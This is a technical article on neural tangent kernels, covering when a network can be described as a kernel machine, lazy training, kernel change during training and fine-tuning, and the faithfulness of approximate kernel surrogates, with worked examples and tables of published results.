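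The full bound has further terms. For losses that are not convex in the parameters, as with most neural networks, one of these terms shrinks with more data if training time is fixed or grows slowly with N. If training time grows in proportion to N, the theorem no longer guarantees that this term shrinks.

In experiments, Γ followed the measured gap well for a ResNet-18 trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10 and for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs. Γ also rose when Chen and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones. They plotted Γ without the remaining terms, so the results support Γ as an indicator of overfitting more than they test the full guarantee.

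### Other kernels with the same predictions

A strict kernel machine, where one exists, is not unique. Connecting the saved parameters of a finite-step run by a different path gives another kernel with the same total, as the earlier comparison of straight and axis-by-axis paths illustrated. Bell and colleagues add that many parameter settings compute the same function, so a run could pass through different parameters and make the same predictions throughout. They state that the kernel along such a path would be equivalent.

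This is right for some changes of parameters but not all, because the tangent kernel depends on the parameters and not only on the function they compute. Reversing the signs of both a and w in the small network leaves every inner product of gradients unchanged. Doubling a and halving w also preserves every prediction, but it makes the tangent kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 0) a quarter as large. To recover the original contributions, the inner product would have to give the parameters unequal weights that undo the rescaling. The rescaling also affects learning. If gradient flow starts from the rescaled parameters and fits (1, 0) completely, the prediction at (0, 1) ends at 0.63 instead of 1.

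The choice of output also changes the training examples' contributions, even when the classifier is the same. A step that raises a two-class score by 0.1 raises the log-probability by about 0.05 when the probability is 0.5, but by about 0.001 when it is 0.99. Two examples that contribute equally to the score, one early in training and one late, could therefore differ by a factor of 50 in their contributions to the log-probability.

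Some kernels meet the strict definition without containing any information about training. For any trained network f, the function K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′) is symmetric and positive semi-definite. If one training example x₁ with a nonzero prediction has the coefficient 1/f(x₁), and all other coefficients and the offset are zero, the kernel machine reproduces f exactly. The strict form limits what a model can learn when the kernel is chosen before training, but a kernel built afterwards can fit any function.

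## When can one fixed kernel replace the training path?

The exact sum over training examples requires the network's parameters at every training step. If the tangent kernel never changed, one copy of the parameters would be enough, and under squared error a single formula would give the final predictions. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks. In networks of ordinary size it usually changes a lot, although it can stay nearly constant when a pretrained model is fine-tuned.

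### Why very wide networks keep their kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where σ is a smooth activation function and every parameter starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√n is the standard scaling in this theory. Without it, the initial output would grow with the width, because a sum of n independent terms with mean zero has a typical size proportional to √n.

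The tangent kernel of this network is an average over the hidden units:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j [σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) x·x′].

By the law of large numbers, the average approaches a fixed value as n grows. Two very wide networks with different random parameters therefore start with almost the same kernel.

Training then barely changes the kernel. The derivative of the output with respect to any one parameter is proportional to 1/√n, so in a fixed training time each parameter moves by a distance of order 1/√n. With 10,000 hidden units, a typical parameter moves by about a hundredth of its initial size. Each term in the average, and so the kernel itself, changes by an amount of order 1/√n at most. The output can still change enough to fit the labels, because each unit changes it by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n and the effects of n units add up.

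Jacot and colleagues apply the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. But infinite width alone does not guarantee that the kernel stays fixed. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/n, and the learning rate is n times larger to compensate, each parameter moves by an amount that does not shrink with the width, and the kernel changes no matter how wide the network is.

### From a constant kernel to kernel regression

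Let X stand for the N training inputs, K for their Gram matrix, and K(x, X) for the row of kernel values between the query and each training input. The loss is half the squared error, so the loss derivatives are f_t(X) − y. If K is constant, gradient flow gives

df_t(X)/dt = −K (f_t(X) − y), with solution f_t(X) − y = e^(−Kt) (f_0(X) − y).

The prediction at the query changes at the rate −K(x, X)(f_t(X) − y). Inserting the solution and integrating up to time T gives

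f_T(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KT)) (y − f_0(X)).

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, the training error shrinks by the factor e^(−κT). Training therefore fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first, and stopping early leaves the others partly unfitted. If K is invertible and training continues indefinitely, the exponential disappears:

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)).

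This is kernel regression without a ridge penalty, fitted to the untrained network's errors. The coefficients K⁻¹(y − f_0(X)) are the same for every query, so only the offset f_0(x) can prevent the formula from being a kernel machine in the strict sense. Multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change the final prediction, because the constant cancels.

Many experiments leave out f_0, the untrained network's output, and fit the kernel directly to the labels. This gives the same predictions only if f_0 is zero or the kernel regression happens to reproduce f_0 at the query.

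### Lazy training

In lazy training, the parameter gradients barely change, so the tangent kernel stays nearly constant. Either great width or a large multiplier on the output can produce it. In the small network f(x) = a(w·x), suppose we multiply every change from the initial output f_0(x) by α, so that the prediction is f_0(x) + α(a(w·x) − f_0(x)). A larger α lets the network fit the same label with smaller changes in its parameters. As before, a = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 1) at the start, and the only training example is (1, 0) with label 1.

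| α | Final value of a and w₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.570 | 1.201 |
| 100 | 0.507 | 1.244 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 1.250 |

Every version fits the training example exactly, but their predictions at the query differ. The limit of 1.25 is the prediction of kernel regression with the initial kernel. So making a network lazy can make the kernel formula accurate by changing what the network learns. This may hurt performance. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2019 in which convolutional networks performed worse as their training became lazier.

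Several common features of training make it less lazy. Large learning rates move the parameters further from their starting values, and weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero. With cross-entropy, a network that classifies all its training examples correctly can always reduce the loss by making its outputs larger, so long training eventually takes it out of the region where its gradients are nearly constant. Dataset size matters too. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the infinite-width equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in practice the number of examples is nearly always much larger.

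### Fixed kernels on the small network

With α back at 1, the small network's prediction at (0, 1) converges to 1.0. Three common ways of using a fixed kernel give different predictions there, although all three fit the training example exactly.

| Construction | Offset at (0, 1) | Share from the training example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with its full training path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
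| Initial kernel, initial offset | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Final kernel, initial offset | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Final kernel, no offset | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one training example x₁, kernel regression changes the prediction at x by the error at x₁ times the ratio K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). Both values are 0.5 in the initial kernel, so the ratio is 1, and raising the prediction at (1, 0) by 0.75 also raises it at (0, 1) by 0.75. During real training the ratio is 1/(2u), where u is the common value of a and w₁, and it falls from 1 to 0.5 as u grows. The prediction at (0, 1) therefore rises by only 0.5 in total. Kernel regression with the initial kernel overshoots this by 0.25 because it keeps the ratio fixed at 1.

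The final kernel has values of 1 and 2, so its ratio is 0.5. Using this kernel throughout applies the late ratio to every correction, and the prediction falls short by 0.125. Removing the offset takes away the query's initial output of 0.5, but the ratio now multiplies the whole label of 1 instead of the missing 0.75, which adds 0.125. The prediction drops from 0.875 to 0.5.

A kernel taken at about t = 0.67, when u is 0.75, would have the correct ratio of 2/3, but choosing that time requires knowing the network's final prediction. The initial kernel without an offset also gives 1.0, by coincidence. If the label were 0.64, the network's prediction at the query would converge to 0.8, while the initial kernel without an offset would give 0.64.

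Another option is to use the trained network's own output as the offset. Agreement with the network is then 1.0 for any kernel, so it is no evidence that the kernel is right.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, generalise the ratio to many training examples and a kernel that changes during training. They prove that, under squared loss, the changes in predictions on a test set equal a matrix times the changes on the training set. In the small network, this matrix is the single number 2/3. When the kernel is constant, the matrix is K(x, X)K⁻¹. Otherwise it depends on the kernels along the whole path. In one of their experiments, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size and settled at 2.4 times. The matrix computed from the path still predicted the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. So a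 matrix can still relate test changes to training changes when the kernel changes a lot, but calculating it requires the path.

### How much the kernel changes in image classifiers

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, as it trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They measured change as one minus the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, which is zero when the matrices are proportional. The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then at a slower, steady rate. The same pattern appeared when they held the learning rate constant, so scheduled reductions in the rate cannot explain the slowdown.

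To see whether these changes were useful, they trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and trained that instead. When they switched after three or four epochs, the test error was at most a third of the error from linearising at initialisation. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, it essentially matched the network's error after the full 200.

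These results make the later kernels look somewhat better than they are. The linear model starts from the partly trained network's predictions, so some of its accuracy comes from those predictions rather than from the kernel. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linear training at the point with the lowest test error.

They then repeated the second stage with the original nonlinear network and the lowest learning rate that still allowed it to converge. If the switch to the second stage came in the first few epochs, the nonlinear network still had a lower error than the linear model. A low learning rate is therefore not enough to make a network of ordinary width lazy.

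In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) tested the tangent kernel without the advantage of inheriting the network's predictions. He took the kernel after different amounts of training and used it to fit a support-vector machine to the same training data. The tasks were to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and to distinguish the digits within each of two similar pairs in MNIST. The main networks had about 100,000 parameters, and he averaged the results over ten runs.

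For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on the cats and dogs, a few epochs of training made the kernel much more accurate. For the convolutional network on the digits, the initial kernel was already good. Where the gains were large, the support-vector machine had a lower test error than the network for much of training, until the network caught up. Long interprets this to mean that the network learned features early and spent most of its training fitting a roughly linear model to them. Networks trained with larger learning rates also ended with better kernels, even though he stopped every run at the same training loss.

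Some tasks need no feature learning. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. Regression with the untrained network's kernel was 99% accurate, and the trained network matched it. In a second test, he added two layers to a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only those to distinguish birds from cats. Regression with the new layers' kernel was most accurate before those layers were trained. But the pretrained layers had already learned useful features, so this test doesn't show that a fully random network would do as well. Both results come from small, two-class problems.

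### The gap widens with more data

Vyas and colleagues measured how fast the test error falls as the training set grows, because a small difference in accuracy on one dataset might suggest that the initial kernel is almost good enough. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, and compared it with its initial kernel and its infinite-width kernel. All three used the same optimiser settings and the scaling under which they would agree at infinite width. In each case the error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is now the number of training examples.

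| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | About 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | About 26 times as much |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | About 42 times as much |

The network still outperformed the infinite-width kernel when it was made much narrower or wider, when the learning rate was tripled or cut to a tenth, when momentum was removed, and when every step used the whole dataset. With a fixed set of 4,000 examples, widening the network first reduced its error and then increased it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The initial kernel's error fell towards the same value as the width grew. The networks therefore do approach the limit that the infinite-width theory describes, but on this task that limit is a worse classifier than a network of moderate width.

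The final kernel did much better. When fitted without an offset to the same n examples used to train the network, it had almost the same error as the network, and fitting it to n fresh examples gave similar results. But this accuracy depends on what the network had already learned. When Vyas and colleagues fitted the kernel to only 500 examples, its error kept falling as they increased the network's training set from 1,000 to about a million, and the extra labels could only help by changing the kernel.

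A final kernel is therefore not an alternative to training the network. It also cannot explain why training found good features, because it already contains them. A single final kernel did not remain adequate as the data grew. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097 when refitted to datasets of different sizes. The kernel from the 64,000-example network had lower errors, as one would expect if a kernel contains much of the benefit of the data used to train its network.

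Vyas and colleagues also dispute that the kernel improves mainly in the first few epochs. On a log-log plot of its test error against training time, the error was nearly flat for the first half epoch and then fell along a straight line through 32 epochs. This is compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements, because each equal improvement on a logarithmic time scale takes more epochs than the last. The point at which the kernel appears to settle therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

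### Recent comparisons in physics and statistics

In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) compared the initial and final kernels of a network that predicts the temperature, in kelvins, below which a material becomes superconducting. The network's only input is the material's chemical composition, and the data cover 16,414 compounds. They then used kernel ridge regression, without an offset, to predict the same temperatures.

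| Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Final kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The final kernel's mean absolute error is only 6% higher than the network's. The untrained kernel's error is about ten times as high, but this probably exaggerates what training added to the kernel. Predicting 0 K for every compound would give a mean absolute error of about 17.5 K, the mean temperature. The untrained kernel does worse than that, so its regression probably has some other problem, such as a badly chosen ridge penalty or numerical instability.

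The network and the final kernel have similar average errors, but their predictions for individual compounds may still differ. If their errors went in opposite directions, their predictions could differ by as much as 4.35 K on average. Similarly, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of inputs. Showing that a kernel reproduces the network's function requires comparing their outputs query by query, preferably including queries unlike the training data.

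*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali, 2026) reconstructs a function that describes the difference between the proton's up and down quarks, using simulated measurements with a known correct answer. It fits a Gaussian process to the data using the network's kernel before training, after 100 epochs and after 5,000 epochs, each time with the network's output at that point as the offset. Most of the improvement in the central prediction had appeared by epoch 100, and further training mainly affected the uncertainty outside the range of the data. Because the offset changed along with the kernel, the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

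Liu and colleagues tested the infinite-width formula on fully connected ReLU networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer. They generated 1,000 data points from a random function whose covariance was the tangent kernel, trained on two thirds of them and tested on the rest. Over 50 trials, the average root-mean-square error was 0.207 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.192 for a network with two. Regression with the matching tangent kernels gave 0.063 in both cases. They conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

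The gap is strikingly large for such wide networks, but its cause is unclear. The data were generated from the kernel, which gave it an advantage. The regression formula also left out the networks' random initial output, and directions with small eigenvalues may have needed more than the 3,000 or 6,000 epochs of training that the networks received. Comparing the two methods at several widths and training times, with the initial output included in the formula, would separate these explanations.

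The experiment gives another reason not to rely on test error alone. A kernel from a different theory, which describes wide networks before any training and takes no account of gradient descent, also had an error of 0.063, practically the same as the tangent kernel's.

### Does fine-tuning keep the kernel fixed?

A pretrained language model already has useful features, so it may need to change very little to learn a new task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) examined this idea with RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random training sets for each task.

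In their definition, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions. A linear approximation has to account for the change in the model's output, and the parameter gradients have to stay about the same. Matching the fine-tuned model's accuracy is necessary for this but not sufficient, so they measured all three:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
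- Linearisation holds if the linear approximation, evaluated at the fine-tuned parameters, gives at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The features count as fixed if the average relative difference between kernel entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, but fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on only 8 of those. On one film-review task with 64 examples per class, the kernel was 89.2% accurate and the fine-tuned model 89.7%. On a task of sorting questions by type, the kernel reached only 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for the fine-tuned model. On a news-topic task, the kernel matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with Adam, even though the fine-tuning did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved this task in the lazy regime, but that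 the best run used a larger rate.

Their thresholds are generous. A relative difference of 2 would allow a kernel entry to triple, and a linear model could pass while missing almost half of the improvement, which would make it a poor substitute for the network. They chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements. The results are good evidence that a fixed kernel can often solve small tasks, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the fine-tuned model's function.

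Malladi and colleagues got the best results when they added a prompt, such as "This is" followed by a blank, so that the model could answer by filling in a word. Without a prompt, the model needed a new output layer, and the kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. A possible explanation from their theory is that a prompt can turn the task into one the pretrained model can nearly solve already, so the loss derivatives start small and the parameters hardly have to move. They prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy when these derivatives vanish as the model gets wider. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide transformers that start from pretrained parameters. Neither limit theorem establishes that a particular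 model is wide enough.

More recent measurements cover much larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, to judge the sentiment of financial texts. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A change in size alone only speeds up or slows down training. Wang and colleagues prove that the initial kernel then describes the training with time rescaled, up to an error that depends on the cosine similarity.

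At a similarity of 0.99, their bound still allows a deviation at each moment of up to 14% of the initial kernel's size times the size of the loss derivatives. Cosine similarity can also hide changes that matter for a particular query, because the largest entries dominate it. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the small network's initial and final kernels have a cosine similarity of 0.94, yet the initial kernel predicts 1.25 at the query instead of 1.0. The measurements make a nearly fixed kernel plausible for LoRA fine-tuning of this kind, but a direct comparison of predictions would be stronger evidence.

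One can also force fine-tuning to be lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² to the loss, where θ_0 is the pretrained model's parameter vector. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where a linear approximation is accurate. They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound grows with training time and does not fall to zero however large λ is, so it offers little assurance for long runs.

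A strong penalty also limits how much the model can learn, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge. With λ = 5, the small network's prediction at (0, 1) settles at 0.577, and kernel ridge regression on the initial kernel, with the initial offset and the same λ, gives 0.568. The gap is now less than 0.01, down from 0.25, but the network predicts only 0.333 for its training example, whose label is 1.

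## How faithful are cheaper approximations of the kernel?

A kernel computed at a single moment doesn't have to be tracked along the training path, but for a classifier it is still very large. With C classes, every pair of inputs has a C × C matrix of kernel values, so the Gram matrix for N training examples has NC rows and NC columns. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, the Gram matrix contains 250 billion numbers. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, put the memory required at more than 1.8 terabytes. The time needed to solve for the coefficients grows with the cube of NC. Storing only one number per pair of images reduces the memory to about 18 gigabytes.

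The common approximations all discard part of the kernel. Most still give kernel machines about as accurate as the network, but their agreement with the network on individual inputs varies widely.

### Summing over the classes

One way to reduce the C × C matrix to a single number is to take the inner product for each class and then add. The result is the trace kernel,

K_tr(x, x′) = Σ_c ∇f_c(x)·∇f_c(x′).

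It ignores the entries that link different classes. The pseudo kernel adds the gradients first:

K_ps(x, x′) = (1/C) [Σ_c ∇f_c(x)]·[Σ_c ∇f_c(x′)].

The pseudo kernel takes less compute than the trace kernel because it uses the gradient of the summed outputs, so each input needs one gradient instead of one for each of the C classes. It equals the trace kernel plus all the dot products between gradients of different classes, with the whole sum divided by C. It is a good substitute for the trace kernel only if those extra products are small or cancel out.

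The off-diagonal entries can fail to cancel even in a tiny classifier. If the small network has two outputs, a(w·x) and a(v·x), with a = 0.5, w = (0.5, 1) and v = (−0.5, −1), the two scores are opposite for every input. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the 2 × 2 matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so the trace kernel is 1 but the pseudo kernel is 0. Changing the shared parameter a moves the two scores in opposite directions and leaves their sum unchanged, so the pseudo kernel does not capture the effect.

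The sum of the scores is an odd basis for a classifier's kernel, because adding the same amount to every score changes the sum but not the softmax probabilities. The justification for using it comes from random networks, in which the gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that in a fully connected ReLU network at initialisation, the relative error of the pseudo kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the network's width.

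The proof does not cover trained networks, and in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments the C × C matrices of trained networks were far from diagonal. Yet after 50 epochs of training, kernel regression gave almost the same predictions with the pseudo kernel as with the full kernel, even though the two kernels had become less similar. This held for four architectures, each trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Mohamadi and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps training separates the classes so clearly that many different kernels lead to similar predictions. If so, similar predictions would be weak evidence that the kernels are similar.

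For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of different outputs had cosine similarities below 0.02 on a legal task. Even similarities this small can add up, because the number of cross-class products grows with the square of the number of outputs. If all the gradients had the same length and all the similarities were +0.02, the cross-class products would outweigh the trace kernel in any model with more than 51 outputs. A language model has tens of thousands, one for each token in its vocabulary. The approximation therefore depends on positive and negative products cancelling. Wang and colleagues derive this cancellation by assuming that the last layer's weight vectors point in independent random directions.

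### Normalisation and random projection

Cosine normalisation divides K(x, x′) by √(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)), so every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. In the single-output network at initialisation, the tangent kernel is 0.5 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), 0.5 between (1, 0) and itself, and 1.25 between (0, 1) and itself, so the normalised value for the pair is 0.63. The result is still a valid kernel because normalising only rescales each feature vector to length one. Normalising also stops examples with very large gradients from dominating the sum.

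Normalizing the kernel discards the length of each gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the parameters. Refitting the coefficients can compensate for the lengths of the training examples' gradients, but not for the length of the query's gradient. If there is no offset, dividing by the length of the query's gradient scales all the class scores at that query by the same factor, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

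Random projection reduces each gradient from p numbers to k by multiplying it by a k × p matrix of random numbers, where p is the number of parameters and k is much smaller. The same matrix is used for every gradient. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As *GraSS* (2025) states it, if k is of the order of log(n)/ε², the projection preserves the distances between n gradients to within a factor of 1 ± ε with high probability. With k = 10,240, the cosine similarity of two nearly orthogonal gradients has a typical error of 1/√k, or about 0.01. For a network with 11 million parameters, the same k reduces each stored gradient from 44 megabytes to 41 kilobytes.

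But kernel regression also inverts the Gram matrix, and preserving distances does not guarantee that the inverse survives. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, analyse expressions of the form

g·(F + λI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are gradients and F is a matrix such as the sum of the training gradients' outer products. Their subject is a method for estimating removal effects, but the matrix identity behind kernel ridge regression turns its predictions into a sum of these expressions, weighted by the labels. The results therefore apply here too.

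Without a ridge penalty, projection preserves these expressions only if k is at least the rank of F, which is typically close to the number of training gradients. Below that, Hu and colleagues prove that no guarantee on the relative error can hold for all gradients. With a penalty λ, the required k depends instead on the effective dimension

d_λ = Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + λ),

where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of F. Eigenvalues far below λ hardly count. If they are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the rank is 4 but the effective dimension is 2.5. In tests with 5,000 training examples, the error began to fall once k reached roughly d_λ.

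Projection introduces a further error for new queries. Part of a new query's gradient may be orthogonal to every training gradient, so it has no effect on the exact kernel. After projection, this part has small random inner products with the training gradients. Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

They also found that an intermediate ridge penalty usually gave the best scores on a standard test of data attribution, even though a larger penalty made the approximation more accurate. A large penalty makes the result insensitive to projection, but it also suppresses information in F.

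Another option is to avoid forming the Gram matrix. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) linearise a trained network around its final parameters and train the linear model by gradient descent, which takes only slightly more compute per epoch than ordinary training. They do this to estimate uncertainty, but the same training could supply a surrogate's coefficients. As in linear regression, each example's coefficient would be −η times the sum of its loss derivatives over the steps. This would use the full kernel, but every query would still need inner products with all the training gradients.

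### Last-layer features and representer points

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, f_c(x) = v_c·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. The gradient with respect to v_c is φ(x), so the tangent kernel for a single output f_c is φ(x)·φ(x′) plus a term from the earlier layers. The last-layer kernel keeps only the first term. It takes very little compute because it needs no gradients.

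In the small network, the last-layer kernel keeps (w·x)(w·x′) and drops a² x·x′. After training on (1, 0) has finished, a = 1 and w = (1, 1), so the hidden value at (1, −1) is zero, and the last-layer kernel between (1, −1) and any input is also zero. The tangent kernel between (1, −1) and the training point is 1. A further correction at (1, 0) would change w and therefore the prediction at (1, −1), but the last-layer kernel omits this effect.

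Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a sum over last-layer similarities can nevertheless reproduce a network's outputs exactly. Suppose that training minimises the mean loss plus λ‖v‖², where v contains the last layer's weights. For a single output, the derivative with respect to v is zero at a stationary point:

(1/N) Σ_i g_i φ(x_i) + 2λv = 0.

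Solving for v and taking the inner product with φ(x) gives

f(x) = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i)·φ(x), with α_i = −g_i/(2λN).

This is a kernel machine in the strict sense, with zero offset. It requires no record of training, because the condition involves only the final weights. With several classes, each example has one coefficient per class.

The formula is exact only at a stationary point with λ above zero. If training stops with a small nonzero derivative r, the sum omits the term r·φ(x)/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, a leftover derivative of 0.001 causes an error of 0.5 in the weights. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training with a more precise optimiser, which they can apply to the last layer alone. For a network already trained without the penalty, they refit the last layer to the network's own outputs. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the refitting and the calculation took less than a minute, and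 the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1.

The representer sum is simple, but it describes only how the last layer combines finished features, so it cannot measure how a training example shaped them. In the small network, holding w at (1, 1) and refitting a with λ = 0.05 gives a = 0.909 and a prediction of 0.909 at (0, 1). The representer formula attributes all of this prediction to the training example, whereas along the training path, half of the prediction at this query came from the untrained network.

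### Comparing surrogates with the network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested several of these kernels by measuring how closely the resulting surrogates matched the network. They computed each kernel from the trained network, then fitted new coefficients and an offset to the training labels with cross-entropy loss, so the coefficients do not come from the network's own training.

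Their main measure is the Kendall rank correlation, τ. For every test input, they took the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the probability that the surrogate gave to it. A pair of inputs is concordant if both models give the higher probability to the same input, and discordant otherwise. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs)/(all pairs),

so τ = 1 means identical rankings, and τ = 0 means that half of the pairs are in the same order. They also reported the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's, and a measure of shared errors. The last is the number of inputs on which both models make the same mistake, divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong.

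With the normalised trace kernel, the results were as follows:

| Network and data | Networks tested | Network accuracy | Accuracy difference (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two MNIST digits | 100 | 99.64% | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, two MNIST digits | 100 | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, two CIFAR-10 classes | 100 | 94.94% | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, two Fashion-MNIST classes | 100 | 97.95% | −2.2 | 0.882 |
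| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.07% | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.33% | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.91% | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, grammatical acceptability | 4 | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

The correlations mean that between 85% and 94% of pairs are in the same order. Higher correlations did not consistently go with smaller accuracy differences. The Fashion-MNIST surrogates had the highest correlation and the largest loss of accuracy, while the fully connected MNIST surrogates matched the network's accuracy almost perfectly and had one of the lowest correlations. The results for each of the three larger image classifiers come from a single network, so there is no estimate of how much they would vary between training runs.

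Engel and colleagues compared six kernels on ResNet18 and BERT. Their embedding kernel sums the inner products of many layers' outputs and doesn't require gradients. All the kernels are normalised unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | Accuracy difference | Shared errors | BERT: τ | Accuracy difference | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
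| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

On ResNet18, every surrogate's accuracy is within about half a point of the network's, but the correlations range from 0.407 to 0.776. The projected pseudo kernel is about as accurate as the trace kernel, yet its correlation of 0.407 means that only 70% of pairs are in the same order. Projection alone lowered the trace kernel's correlation by just 0.039, so most of the pseudo kernel's drop probably comes from adding the classes' gradients together. However, the comparison does not include an unprojected pseudo kernel, and projection limits the pseudo kernel more severely, because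 its feature vectors have 10,240 entries in total, while the projected trace kernel's have 10,240 for each of the ten classes.

A surrogate can choose nearly the same classes as the network even when their correlation is low. Given the accuracies and shared errors on ResNet18, the surrogate that uses the projected pseudo kernel can disagree with the network about the class of at most 2.4% of test images, compared with 2.0% for the trace kernel. The two surrogates differ from the network mainly in which images they are more confident about. Most of these images have a probability close to 1, and a reversal between 0.9990 and 0.9991 lowers τ as much as one between 0.1 and 0.9.

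For BERT, the two measures give almost opposite rankings. The trace kernel has the highest correlation, but its surrogate's predictions differ from the network's on about 6.5% of sentences, compared with about 1.6% for the last-layer kernel, which has one of the lowest correlations. Engel and colleagues recommend the trace kernel because of its correlations, but acknowledge that the shared errors make the choice less clear. For explaining BERT's decisions rather than its degrees of confidence, the last-layer kernel looks like the better surrogate.

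The costs differ much more than the accuracies do:

| Network | Trace | Projected trace | Projected pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |

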